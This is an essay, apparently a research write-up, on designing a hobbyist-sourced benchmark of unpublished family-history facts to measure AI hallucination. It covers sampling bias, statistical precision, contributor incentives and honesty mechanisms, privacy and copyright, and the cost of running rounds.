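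Stelter and Alburez-Gutierrez (2022), in *Representativeness is crucial for inferring demographic processes from online genealogies*, reached a less reassuring conclusion from the same data. They compared how many more years a 30-year-old man could expect to live according to the Geni profiles and according to national statistics. For the German Empire in the 1870s, the men in the family trees lived 7.0 years longer than the national figure. They outlived university scholars, the paper's example of an elite, by only 1.7 years. In the Netherlands, where the trees cover more of the population, the gap with the national figure was only 2.5 years.

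The two findings are compatible. Almost everybody who died in Vermont in 1990 left good records, whatever their education, but a German labourer who died in 1875 was much less likely to appear in a family tree than a professor. Stelter and Alburez-Gutierrez found that when the trees covered a smaller share of a population, the lifespans they recorded were closer to those of the scholars (a correlation of −0.74). Kaplanis and colleagues reported that average lifespans in the trees closely followed historical figures, with an R² of 0.95. That means the two rise and fall together, which would still be true if the trees added seven years to every life.

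Trees also leave people out because of how genealogists build them. *Analysing Biases in Genealogies Using Demographic Microsimulation* (Calderón-Bernal, Alburez-Gutierrez and Zagheni, 2025) simulated the population of Sweden from 1751 to 2022, using real birth and death rates. It then treated a tenth of the simulated people alive at the end as genealogists and traced their direct ancestors back nine generations. Nobody in these trees had died before the age of 15, because children who died that young left no descendants to trace them. On average, the trees overstated life expectancy at birth by about a third. They also understated the number of children women had by 42 per cent, or by 66 per cent if ancestors who appeared in several trees were counted each time.

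Adding all the ancestors' other children cut the error in life expectancy to 1.8 per cent. Organisers of a hobbyist test could likewise ask contributors for facts about their ancestors' brothers and sisters, including those who died young or had no children. They should also check the balance between men and women, because the Geni sample used in *Examining the trade-offs between human fertility and longevity over three centuries* had 26 per cent more records for men than for women.

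A local historian who works through every entry in a register avoids much of this problem. *Family reconstitution and online genealogies to analyze the sex-specific differential mortality*, a German study, compared the Geni data with family reconstitution, a method that rebuilds families from local records. Reconstitution overstated adult life expectancy by less, although it was less accurate than Geni at older ages. Organisers could make use of a register's full coverage by choosing entries at random, since most contributors would probably choose a striking entry, such as a murdered innkeeper, over an ordinary one, such as a labourer's infant daughter.

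Longer lives in a family tree bias a hallucination rate only if models hallucinate more or less often about well-recorded people than about others. A model may have more information about a professor's family and so make fewer mistakes. But Fan and colleagues found that models guessed more often about obscure real works than about invented ones, so a family with only a slight online presence might also lead a model to guess.

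### Uneven coverage of places

Citizen science records depend on where volunteers live and what they like to look at. A bird that nests beside a popular footpath will appear in eBird far more often than an equally common one in a remote swamp. Geni is also crowdsourced, and its coverage is just as uneven. Of the about 16 million profiles that Kaplanis and colleagues could place on a map, 55 per cent were in Europe, 30 per cent in North America, and only 15 per cent in the rest of the world, where most people live. A small group of users had created most of the profiles, which Kaplanis and colleagues describe as usual for crowdsourcing.

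A hobbyist test in English would probably be at least as uneven. Its results would show a good deal about how often models hallucinate about graves in Dorset, but almost nothing about how often they do so about graves in Bihar. Expanding the test from 2,000 items to 20,000 would not help if the items came from the same counties.

### An attempt to fill a gap

One way to improve coverage is to build a dataset around people whom other tests leave out, as a team at the City University of New York did with the Black Knowledge Erasure Dataset and a companion set on Puerto Rican history. According to the AI Hallucinations Project's *Final White Paper*, scripts sent questions about the nineteenth and twentieth centuries to GPT-5, Gemini and Claude. People then checked the replies against collections such as those of the Schomburg Center for Research in Black Culture. The resulting database records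 147 mistakes by the models, sorted into types such as invented figures, misattributions and "erasure by omission". Each entry includes the question, the model's reply and a correction.

The collection is useful to teachers, who are among its intended audience. It also shows organisers which kinds of mistake to look for in subjects they may not know well. But its answers come from public archives, so it tests models on rare published facts and gives little evidence of how they handle private ones.

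The set of 147 mistakes also can't be used to calculate a hallucination rate, because it leaves out the correct replies. If the mistakes came from 200 replies, the models were wrong 74 per cent of the time, but if they came from 2,000, the rate was only 7 per cent. The project's website has charts comparing hallucination rates, but the white paper doesn't give the number of correct replies. The scripts saved the models' raw replies, so it should have been possible to count the correct ones too.

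Readers can calculate an error rate from the teacher Ernest Crim III's test of models on Black history, because they know how many questions each model answered. According to Proof News' *TikTok Teacher Ernest Crim III Gives AI Models a “C” In Black History*, he asked five models the same 11 questions and assessed all 55 replies. Eleven questions are too few for a precise result, and one of them, which asked for a definition of racism, has no single right answer.

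### Questions chosen because a model failed

Hobbyists will be tempted to try their questions on a chatbot first and submit only the ones it gets wrong, especially if the organisers offer prizes for stumping models. This selection on failure can make a good model look worse than a bad one.

Suppose contributors write 1,000 questions. Half of them are tempting, like the one about Averill's grave, because there is a natural guess. Models A and B each invent answers to 50 per cent of the tempting questions and 10 per cent of the others, or 30 per cent overall. Model C is worse, with 60 and 20 per cent, or 40 per cent overall. The contributors try all the questions on A and submit only the 300 it gets wrong, of which 250 are tempting and 50 are not. If each model makes its mistakes independently within the two groups, these are the results to expect:

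| Model | Invents answers, all 1,000 questions | Invents answers, 300 submitted questions |
|---|---|---|
| A, counting the replies that contributors saw | 30% | 100% |
| B | 30% | 43% |
| C | 40% | 53% |

A fails 100 per cent of the questions only because the contributors discarded every question it handled well. B is just as good as A but seems more than twice as reliable, and even C appears far better than A. The failure rates for B and C are also too high, because tempting questions now make up five-sixths of the test instead of half.

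Asking A the questions again wouldn't solve the problem. Its error rate would fall to 43 per cent, the same as B's, if its mistakes were pure chance, and would stay at 100 per cent if it repeated every one. A real model would probably fall between the two, and so might the next model from the same company if it inherited some of A's tendencies.

The simplest protection is to have contributors write their questions before they consult any model, and submit all of them. If some have already tried their questions on a chatbot, they should say which one and how many questions they discarded. The organisers can then leave that chatbot out of the ranking, though the remaining questions will still be harder than average. Artificial Analysis selected questions in a similar but milder way when it removed those that had become too easy from AA-Omniscience. This keeps the test difficult, but the scores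 then apply only to difficult questions.

### How much 2,000 items are worth

Even an unselected set of 2,000 items contains less information than 2,000 independent items would. Items from one contributor resemble each other because they come from the same parish, the same few documents and one person's way of asking questions. If a model invents an answer to one item about Coldwell's graves, it is more likely to invent an answer to the next.

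Statisticians measure this resemblance with the within-person correlation, ρ. If a model invents answers to 30 per cent of items overall and ρ is 0.2, then after inventing an answer to one of a contributor's items, it has a 44 per cent chance of inventing an answer to another item from the same person. If it doesn't invent an answer to the first, the chance is 24 per cent. With no correlation, both chances would be 30 per cent.

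When each contributor supplies *m* items, the number of items has to be divided by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

For 100 people with 20 items each and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. The 2,000 items therefore carry as much information as 2,000 / 4.8, or about 417, independent ones. The usual 95 per cent margin of error for a rate *p* is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

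where *n* is the number of independent items. At a rate of 30 per cent, the margin is 2.0 percentage points for 2,000 independent items but 4.4 points for 417. The table shows how it changes with the number of contributors.

| Contributors | Items from each | Total items | Equivalent independent items | Margin of error at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 96 | ±9.2 points |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 417 | ±4.4 points |
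| 400 | 5 | 2,000 | 1,111 | ±2.7 points |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | ±2.0 points |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 481 | ±4.1 points |

Finding more contributors helps much more than getting more items from the same ones. If items from the same person have a correlation of 0.2, 100 people can never provide more information than 500 independent items would, however many items each person contributes. Under the same assumption, the limit for MonperrusBench, which samples one person, would be five.

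The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, and the organisers would have to estimate the real one from a trial round. For 100 people with 20 items each, the margin would be 2.8 points if the correlation were 0.05 and 6.5 points if it were 0.5. The correlation could also differ between models.

The margin of error grows if a few people supply most of the items, as on Geni. Suppose ten enthusiasts send 110 items each and 90 other people send ten each. The total is still 2,000 items from 100 people, but at a correlation of 0.2 they give only about as much information as 145 independent items, and the margin is 7.5 points. Organisers could therefore limit how many items they take from each person. Contributors from the same village or local society may also resemble each other, which would widen the margin further.

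Comparisons between models can be more precise than these margins suggest. All the models answer the same items, so a parish that prompts unusually many false answers affects all of them to some extent. The organisers can estimate the uncertainty in the difference between two models' scores by repeatedly drawing 100 contributors at random from their list, allowing repeats, and recalculating the difference each time. They must keep each contributor's items together, because drawing items individually would ignore the similarities between items from the same contributor.

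### Reweighting the results

If the organisers know how their collection differs from the population they care about, they can partly correct for it. They divide the items into groups, calculate the model's hallucination rate in each, and average the rates, weighting each by the group's share of that population. Pollsters do the same when too few young people answer a survey.

Suppose a collection has the same geographic spread as Geni, with 1,700 of its 2,000 items from Europe and North America and 300 from elsewhere. The organisers want each region to count roughly in proportion to its population, so they give Europe and North America 15 per cent of the weight and the other regions 85 per cent. With the first table's rates of 20 per cent for Europe and North America and 50 per cent for elsewhere, this weighting raises the overall rate from 24.5 to 45.5 per cent.

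The correction widens the margin of error from 1.8 to 4.8 points, because the 300 items from elsewhere now determine most of the result. The 4.8-point figure treats items from the same contributor as independent, so the margin would be much wider if only a handful of people supplied those 300 items.

Organisers could weight by period and rarity as well as region. They could measure the rarity of published facts as Kandpal and colleagues did, by counting documents that mention both the subject and the answer. Unpublished facts have no such documents, so they would need a substitute measure, such as how much text about the village is online. Five regions, four periods and three levels of rarity make 60 groups, with an average of 33 items each. Even if those items were independent, the margin of error for a single group would be about 16 percentage points at a rate of 30 per cent. A common solution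 is to adjust the weights to match the target's regions, then its periods, then its levels of rarity, and repeat until all three match.

Reweighting can't supply a group that is missing. The hobbyists' items in the first table include nothing about rules, prices and services, which make up 80 per cent of the users' questions. The other two subjects are equally common among those questions, and weighting them equally gives a rate of 35 per cent. This matches the users' rate only because the model's rate on the missing subject also happens to be 35 per cent. If it were 60 per cent, the users' rate would be 55 per cent, but the reweighted figure would still be 35. Weights also assume that the items in a group are typical of it. If every item from Nigeria concerned two professors' families in Lagos, extra weight would only make those families count for more. The same problem would arise if the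 only items on African American history before 1870 concerned the few people named in the records. Nor can weights correct for contributors choosing questions because the model failed them, unless the contributors kept a record of the questions they discarded.

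## Why hobbyists would take part, and what keeps them honest

Even a well-balanced collection depends on people being willing to contribute and telling the truth, as the fifth premise assumes. Genealogists already give away a great deal of work, so it is plausible that hobbyists would contribute. Their honesty is harder to establish, because a contributor who invents a private fact may be the only person who knows it was invented.

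### What genealogists enjoy

Shan and Luther (2025), in *Reexamining Technological Support for Genealogy Research, Collaboration, and Education*, interviewed ten experts, nine of them with professional credentials, and ten amateurs with no more than five years' experience. Some amateurs researched genealogy out of curiosity or for fun, or hoped to find an ancestor in one of the original colonies. Some would not hire a professional because they enjoyed solving the mystery themselves. Many also wanted to share what they found, to reach relatives and to help other researchers. Interviewees could claim $20 for their time, and a couple turned it down.

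People who volunteer for an hour's interview are probably more generous than most, and nobody asked them about writing questions for an AI test. But volunteers in citizen science give similar reasons. Raddick and colleagues (2013) surveyed about 11,000 people who classify galaxies for the Galaxy Zoo project, and some 40 per cent said their main motive was to contribute to original research. A hobbyist test could also give volunteers that chance.

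The interviews also suggest that hobbyists would lose enthusiasm when writing up their items. Each item needs a citation and a written argument, but many amateurs put little effort into organising their research. One called hers "a really ugly draft". Even the experts found full reports very time-consuming. One of them said that professionals at first join every online group and share everything they know, then burn out, so organisers who rely on the same few experts to check everything may lose them.

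Secrecy is a bigger obstacle. If the descendant posts Averill's burial place on a public family tree, an unknown cousin may get in touch within a week, but saving it for a test rules that out until the organisers retire the item. The organisers could ease this problem by promising a release date and letting contributors publish earlier if they give notice, so that the item can come out of the test. They could also send contributors the models' replies to their questions and credit them by name in the results. But they shouldn't list names next to parishes while the items are in use, because that may be enough to find somebody's online tree.

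### What payment changes

Money can weaken the motives that volunteers already have. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini sent Israeli school students out to collect for charity. All of them heard a talk about the importance of the work, and some were also promised 1 or 10 per cent of what they collected, paid by the researchers. The unpaid students collected the most, an average of 239 shekels, compared with 154 at 1 per cent and 219 at 10 per cent.

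The result is a reason to avoid token fees, although collecting for charity differs from writing up a burial. Organisers could instead cover the cost of copies and travel, or donate to the contributor's local history society, since neither puts a price on each fact. A fee per item would also attract people with no interest in history, who could use a chatbot to invent a hundred plausible villagers in a few minutes.

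### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known attempt to buy difficult questions from experts is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of 2,500 academic questions from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI. The organisers, who describe the test in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also be a co-author of the paper. Nearly 1,000 people contributed. The rules allowed questions based on unpublished research and on details as narrow as local customs.

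Contributors had to try each question on several leading models and could submit it only if the models failed. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models got wrong. Reviewers with graduate degrees helped improve these and narrowed them to 6,000 candidates, from which the organisers and expert reviewers chose the final set. Contributors gave their name, institution and reasoning with each question.

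This filter makes it more likely that a surviving question has a wrong key. A model that gives the true answer to a wrongly keyed question appears to fail, so the question passes. Suppose experts write 1,000 questions and 50 have wrong keys. If models never happen to give the wrong answer in the key, the filter has these effects:

| Share of correctly keyed questions that models answer | Correct keys left | Wrong keys left | Share of keys that are wrong |
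|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| 20% | 760 | 50 | 6% |
| 80% | 190 | 50 | 21% |
| 95% | about 48 | 50 | 51% |

Even if the same experts made the same number of mistakes, their tests would get much worse as models improved. Careful review could remove the wrong answer keys, but HLE's reviewers didn't have to check an author's reasoning in full if doing so would take more than five minutes.

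In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI programs that search scientific papers, checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It estimated that published research contradicted the answers to 29 per cent of them, plus or minus 3.7 points, and blamed the incentive to write questions that models would get wrong. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the estimate combined human review with AI analysis, and that FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of questions. One question it criticised was which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The answer key lists oganesson, but scientists have made only a handful of oganesson atoms, and the element may not be a gas.

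The organisers responded with their own review. In a revised version of *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), Phan, Gatti and colleagues report that experts disagreed with about 18 per cent of the answers in a sample of biology, chemistry and health questions. The figure rises to 25 per cent if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question, so the counting rule may explain much of the gap between the two estimates. Even 18 per cent is high for an answer key, although disagreement doesn't prove that an answer is wrong.

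A team at the Chinese company Alibaba later checked the whole test (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *HLE-Verified*). They confirmed 668 questions as they stood, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some of the repaired questions had faults only in the explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score. On the text-only questions whose wording or answer had changed, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14 to 52 per cent. Its overall accuracy rose from 33 to 43 per cent, which implies that the team had changed the wording or answer of about a quarter of the text-only questions. The ranking of the seven models with full results stayed the same.

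These gains may be somewhat overstated. The team used repeated answers from several models to help find and check errors, so some corrections may have moved the answer key towards answers that models tend to give. Alibaba's own Qwen was also one of the models tested, though its gain was about average.

Zhai and colleagues judged the answer valid for fewer than 30 per cent of the humanities and social science questions they could not confirm at first. They marked most of the others as uncertain, not wrong. They attempted repairs only in mathematics, the sciences and computing, where experts can work out the answer again. The uncertain questions matter most for a test of family history, because nobody can work out where Averill is buried without the documents. Organisers therefore need to collect the documents with the question.

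### Paying for agreement

Rein and colleagues paid people to write GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry published in 2023. Writers earned a bonus when other experts in the field chose the intended answer, and another when skilled people from different fields got the question wrong despite having web access. The people checking the questions also earned more for correct answers. Pay averaged about $95 an hour.

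A GPQA writer with a wrong key would therefore tend to lose money, because the other experts would disagree. An HLE contributor with the same wrong key would more easily get the question past the models, and might win a prize if the reviewers missed the mistake. GPQA's experts still chose the intended answer only 65 per cent of the time, or 74 per cent excluding mistakes they later recognised. People from other fields chose it 34 per cent of the time.

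Organisers can adapt this to private facts by giving a second genealogist the documents without the conclusion. If the second genealogist also decides that the man in the grave is the wheelwright from Marden Parva, both earn the bonus. Contributors then have a reason to include the awkward evidence about the cousin, since a checker who found it independently could reach a different conclusion. But because the bonus depends on agreement about the documents, a contributor could still earn it with fake ones.

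### The invented wheelwright

A contributor sends the organisers a question about Averill, the answer, and an account of what the sexton's book contains. Someone who had no such book could make up the same text, and a web search wouldn't contradict it because the fact is supposed to be unpublished. No test of the text alone can show whether the contributor is honest. One of the experts told Shan and Luther that genealogical work without documentation "could be fiction somebody have just made up".

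The damage from an invented record depends on how the organisers use it. If the question is about an unpublished burial, a model should abstain whether Averill existed or not, so a few fakes would hardly affect the share of questions that models answer confidently. They would distort a comparison between real and invented villagers more, since some of the "real" ones would be invented too. A marker would also penalise a model for correctly replying that Averill never existed, and the organisers couldn't use an invented answer to detect that the true one had leaked.

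### Peer prediction

Economists have designed payments that encourage honesty even when nobody can check the answers. In peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, each person's pay depends on what somebody else reports.

For example, two people separately read a faded burial entry that names either Marden Parva or Coldwell. Experience shows that 90 per cent of such entries name Marden Parva, and each reader reads the name correctly 80 per cent of the time. Out of 1,000 entries, a reader will correctly see "Coldwell" in 80 and mistakenly see it in 180. A reader who sees "Coldwell" is therefore right only about 31 per cent of the time, and the chance that the other reader sees it too is

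0.31 × 0.8 + 0.69 × 0.2 ≈ 38.5 per cent.

If the organisers simply paid for matching answers, this reader would do better to write "Marden Parva". Peer prediction avoids this by treating each report as a forecast of the other person's report. "Coldwell" counts as a forecast that the other reader will say Coldwell with a probability of 38.5 per cent. A similar calculation gives 21.6 per cent for "Marden Parva". The payment is

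100 × [1 − (outcome − forecast)²],

where the outcome is 1 if the other reader says Coldwell and 0 if not. The average payments are as follows:

| The other reader | What this reader saw | Pay for "Coldwell" | Pay for "Marden Parva" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the entry and reports honestly | Coldwell | **76.3** | 73.5 |
| Reads the entry and reports honestly | Marden Parva | 80.2 | **83.1** |
| Hasn't seen the entry and guesses Coldwell 5% of the time | Coldwell | 84.1 | **92.5** |
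| Always writes "Marden Parva" | Either | 85.2 | **95.3** |

When both people read the entry, each earns more by reporting it honestly, whatever it says. When the other person hasn't read it, their guess doesn't depend on the entry, and the contributor earns more by reporting the usual parish than the true one. The last row shows another weakness. Two readers who agree to write "Marden Parva" every time, without looking, earn more than two honest ones.

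### The Bayesian truth serum

Peer prediction requires the organisers to know how common each answer is and how well people read. In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, which gets this information from the participants. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of the group will give each possible answer. The score is

ln(x_k / ȳ_k) + Σ x_j ln(y_j / x_j),

where *k* is the person's own answer, x_j is the actual share of people giving answer *j*, y_j is the person's prediction of that share, and ȳ_k is the geometric average of everybody's predictions for answer *k*. The first part rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. The second part penalises bad predictions.

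Suppose organisers ask ten local historians whether the churchyard at Marden Parva had closed by February 1847. Four say yes and predict that 30 per cent of the group will say yes. Six say no and predict that 10 per cent will say yes.

| Answer | Actual share | Average predicted share | Score for the answer | Score for the predictions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 40% | 15.5% | 0.95 | −0.02 | 0.92 |
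| No | 60% | 81.4% | −0.31 | −0.31 | −0.62 |

The minority wins because more people answered "yes" than the group predicted. People who know something tend to expect more agreement with their answer than others expect, so they expect their true answer to be more common than the group predicts. Prelec proved that honesty is the best strategy if everyone else is honest, the group is large enough and its members started from the same beliefs.

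If the descendant is the only participant, any answer they give has a share of 100 per cent. If they predict that share correctly, they score ln(1) + 0 = 0 whether they tell the truth or lie. Adding nine people who have never heard of the sexton's book makes this worse, because a lie can then earn a positive score. If the nine all name other places and everybody predicts a share of 1 per cent for Coldwell, the descendant's answer scores ln(0.10/0.01), or about 2.3, before the penalty for predictions. An invented churchyard would score the same if everybody predicted the same share for it. Like the Dawid–Skene method, both schemes need several people who know something about the same matter, and there may be only one such person for a private fact.

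### Checks that still work

Organisers can check documents more easily than they can check people. A photograph of one line is weak evidence now that software can generate a convincing page, but the contributor could turn the pages of the sexton's book on a video call, or take it to a record office for an archivist to examine. The organisers could also contact the book's owner separately. The owner might collude, but would usually have little reason to. An old photocopy held by another relative would be even better evidence, although anyone with a copy could leak it.

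Checking every item this way would be too much work, so the organisers could select some at random after the contributor has submitted them all. If they examine five of a contributor's 20 items and can always recognise a fake, their chances of finding at least one are:

| Invented items out of 20 | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 4 | 72% |
| 10 | 98% |

A contributor who gets £10 per item and loses everything if an audit finds a fake has a good reason to be honest. Sending 19 true items earns £190. Adding one invented item raises the possible payment to £200, but the 25 per cent risk of being caught reduces the average to £150. An unpaid contributor has even less to gain by cheating. The organisers should explain at the start that they choose items for audit at random, because people can take questions about their family research as an insult. One amateur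 whom Shan and Luther interviewed was reluctant to return to an online group after some of its members rudely doubted her findings.

Pay tied to gold questions is more useful for evidence checkers. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) analysed a contract that pays a basic wage plus a bonus for passing a hidden test made up of these questions. Their main point is that people adjust their effort to the pass mark. If the mark is 70 per cent, a checker needs an accuracy of about 83 per cent to have a 96 per cent chance of passing a 20-question test. With 100 questions, 77 per cent accuracy is enough for the same chance. A longer test measures accuracy more precisely but lets people aim closer to the mark, so organisers should set the mark near the accuracy they want.

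This adjustment also reduces the benefit of adding gold questions. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that, with the best contract for a chosen level of effort, the remaining uncertainty about who gets the bonus shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where *n* is the number of gold questions. Going from 25 to 100 questions reduces that uncertainty only by a factor of about 2.4. If people's effort stayed the same whatever the rules, the uncertainty would shrink exponentially as *n* grew.

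The paper recommends gold questions that have certain answers and look like the rest of the work. An experiment with 90 online workers compared these with obvious attention checks, such as an instruction to select the first option. Workers who got all the realistic gold questions right were also more accurate on the ordinary questions than workers who missed any. The gap was smaller for the attention checks. The experiment shows that realistic questions identify careful workers better, but not that the bonus made anyone more careful. Contributors know which items are their own, so random audits have to be used to check their work instead.

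### Relatives who never agreed to take part

Contributors cannot consent on behalf of living relatives such as cousins. *AI Ethics, Accuracy, and Privacy* advises genealogists to keep private details of living people out of prompts where possible, and to take care with adoptions, medical details and criminal matters. A less cautious amateur told Shan and Luther that he searched online for possible living relatives from DNA-testing sites, which he compared to "doxing", or exposing someone's identity.

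DNA findings are especially sensitive because they often concern adoption or birth outside marriage, where paper records are scarce. A question can reveal such a secret even if the answer stays private. For example, "Which family adopted the daughter Mary Pike had in 1951?" would reveal to the model's developer that Mary had a daughter and gave her up, and both may still be alive. Organisers should exclude such questions, however good the evidence is.

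Data protection law protects the dead much less than the living. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK version cover only living people, although EU countries can make their own rules for the dead, and Denmark extends protection for ten years after death. Averill, who died in 1847, has no rights under these laws. But information about a dead person can also be information about a living one, as with an inherited disease. The GDPR exempts purely personal and household activities, which usually covers people researching their own families, but an organised evaluation could not rely on that exemption. A simple rule would be to accept only questions about people who died at least a century ago, and to reject even those if the answer could embarrass or identify someone alive.

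The records may belong to other people too. Archives often allow readers to take photographs only for private study, and subscription websites commonly limit what customers can do with the images. Nobody owns the fact that Averill is buried at Coldwell, but use of a photograph of the page can be restricted. In the United Kingdom, an unpublished notebook can stay in copyright until the end of 2039 even if its writer died in the 1850s. The descendant therefore needs permission from the sexton's family to use the book, and possibly from whoever inherited the copyright.

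Organisers can keep the photograph and the contributor's name from the company that runs the model, but the question itself discloses Averill's name, trade, village, age and month of death. Contributors should know before signing a consent form that they can withdraw an item from later rounds but can't take back a question already sent to a company. The organisers should also read the models' replies before publishing them, because a model that lacks information about where a man is buried may generate a false claim that he committed a crime or had a second wife, and his descendants could find it online.

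## Running such an evaluation at scale

With permission from the sexton's family, the descendant could write up Averill's grave as a test item in an evening. A precise test needs about 2,000 such items, and each can be used only once. The design below is an illustration that nobody has run, and every figure without a named source is an assumption.

### One round from start to finish

The organisers write to family history societies in many regions, because contributors from one area tend to have similar records. They need 400 contributors, so if one in fifty people who see the invitation finishes the work, about 20,000 people have to see it. Combs-Bennett's survey reached 1,164 genealogists, but filling in a survey is much quicker than writing up evidence.

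Most genealogy programs can save a family tree as a GEDCOM file, a text file in which a short tag marks each detail. Averill's name would follow the tag NAME, his trade would follow OCCU, and his burial place would be on a PLAC line under BURI. A small program on the descendant's computer reads the file, skips anyone who died less than a century ago, and fills in a template such as "Which burial ground holds the grave of [name], [trade] of [village], who died in [month and year] aged [age]?" It shows the completed questions in random order, and the descendant keeps the first six whose answers are based on an unpublished document, so they can't pick only the striking ones.

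*KGHaluBench* (2026) similarly fills in templates from a public database of linked facts. It prompts the model for an overview of about 200 words that includes three particular details, so a marker has several claims to check in each reply. A hobbyist's template should call for a single fact.

The wording of a question can also affect how often models hallucinate. In *PhantomBench*, models hallucinated 33.4 per cent of the time when asked what a non-existent term or name meant, but 16.2 per cent of the time when asked whether it existed. The organisers should therefore give every model the same wording, and use the same templates for real and invented villagers.

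The round then continues as follows:

1. The descendant adds a photograph of each document and the reasons for thinking that it refers to the right person. As controls, the descendant also writes one question about a published fact from the parish and one about an invented villager.
2. An organiser searches online for each of the 2,400 private facts. Suppose that 400 turn up, which leaves an average of five per contributor.
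3. A second genealogist reworks one random item from each contributor without seeing the conclusion. If 20 of these 400 keys are wrong, the share of wrong keys in the whole collection is probably between 3 and 8 per cent.
4. The organisers put all 2,800 questions, including the controls, to ten models without web search. They ask each question twice, once with a warning that it is better to abstain than to guess. This produces 56,000 replies.
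5. A program removes the models' names and shuffles the replies, and people mark them as correct, wrong, abstained or a labelled guess.
6. The organisers retire every item they have sent to a company.

A program could do some of the marking. *KGHaluBench* uses Llama 3.2 3B, a model small enough for an ordinary computer, to sort replies into "Abstained" and "Answered". These two categories don't separate labelled guesses from other replies, so a person would still have to pick them out.

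### The hours it would take

| Task | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors read the rules, sign consent forms and write two controls | 2 hours × 400 people | 800 |
| Contributors write up private items | 1 hour × 2,400 items | 2,400 |
| Organisers recruit contributors and answer their questions | 1 hour × 400 people | 400 |
| Organisers search for the facts online | 10 minutes × 2,400 items | 400 |
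| Second genealogists rework items | 45 minutes × 400 items | 300 |
| Markers read replies | 15 seconds × 56,000 replies | 233 |
| Total | | 4,533 |

Each contributor spends eight hours. The remaining 1,333 hours would take one full-time employee most of a year. At 5 cents a reply, the companies would charge $2,800.

Only the checking time has a measured precedent. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026), two experts solved and checked problems based on textbooks, which took about 24 minutes each. Old handwriting and multiple documents should take longer, and a case like the two Thomas Averills could take a day. The total depends most on the hour allowed for writing up each item. If the write-up took two hours instead, the total would rise to 6,933.

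At a within-person correlation of 0.2, the 2,000 private items provide as much information as 1,111 independent ones. On the same assumptions, 100 people with 20 items each would need 3,358 hours and provide as much information as 417 independent items. The larger group needs 35 per cent more time but provides 2.7 times the information.

The best number of items per person depends on how much work each new contributor brings. Let *F* be the hours a contributor requires however many items they supply, *c* the hours for each item that reaches the test, and ρ the correlation. The hours per independent item are lowest when each person supplies

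√[F(1 − ρ) / (cρ)] items.

Here *F* is about 3.9 hours, which covers joining, recruitment, one check and marking the controls. The value of *c* is about 1.5 hours, including time spent on items the search rules out. The formula gives 3.2 items.

| Items per contributor | Hours per contributor | Equivalent independent items | Hours per independent item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4 | 1.0 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 8.4 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
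| 5 | 11.3 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 18.8 | 3.6 | 5.3 |
| 20 | 33.6 | 4.2 | 8.1 |

Asking each person for three items would be slightly more efficient than asking for five, but the organisers would then need about 520 people to get the same amount of information. Five is a sensible number if recruiting more people is harder than getting more time from each one. If a trial round showed a correlation of 0.05, the best number of items would rise to about seven.

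### Fresh items each year

Each item can be used in only one round of testing, but that round can include as many models as the organisers can test at the same time. Testing ten models together takes 2,000 items, compared with 20,000 if each is tested separately when it comes out. The table assumes that models are tested together and that each contributor supplies five items.

| Schedule | Fresh items a year | Contributors a year | Hours a year | Margin of error in each round, at a rate of 30% |
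|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round of 2,000 | 2,000 | 400 | 4,533 | ±2.7 points |
| Four rounds of 500 | 2,000 | 400 | 4,533 | ±5.4 points |
| Four rounds of 2,000 | 8,000 | 1,600 | 18,133 | ±2.7 points |

One large round a year looks feasible if the assumptions about recruitment are roughly right. Four rounds would require invitations to reach 80,000 people a year, and nothing in the surveys or interviews with genealogists suggests that so many would do a day's work on a test. Testing models with downloadable weights uses up no items, because the organisers can run those models offline.

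### Who keeps the answers

The organisers could hold all the keys and evidence in one place. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started a service of this kind, described in the road map for its AI Technology Evaluation (NIST, 2026). Data providers submit an unpublished dataset and a task, and NIST tests models in a closed-off system and publishes the scores with their uncertainty. The service opened in July 2026 with three tests and results for one model. NIST will accept very few more datasets at first and will choose them partly by how easy they are to add, so a collection of handwritten burial records may have to wait.

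A central body can apply one marking standard to every reply, correct a faulty answer key and mark the replies again. But a single leak could expose all 2,000 items. Contributors also have to hand over photographs of documents that may belong to someone else.

Under local marking, contributors keep their answer keys and evidence at home and return only scores. Hospitals already evaluate AI in a similar way. *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a platform that sends models to hospitals and other data owners, who run them on their own patients' data and send back only the results. A brain tumour project used it to test 41 models at 32 sites on six continents. Even these users, who were research groups with technical staff, complained that the instructions were limited and that error reports were too brief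 to help them fix problems.

Contributors can't run leading models on their laptops, and companies are unlikely to send their models to 400 contributors. The organisers would therefore collect the models' replies and send them, without the models' names, to the people who wrote the questions. Each contributor would mark 140 replies, which would take 35 minutes at 15 seconds each.

This keeps photographs with their owners, but the company still receives the question, which can do more damage than a leaked key.

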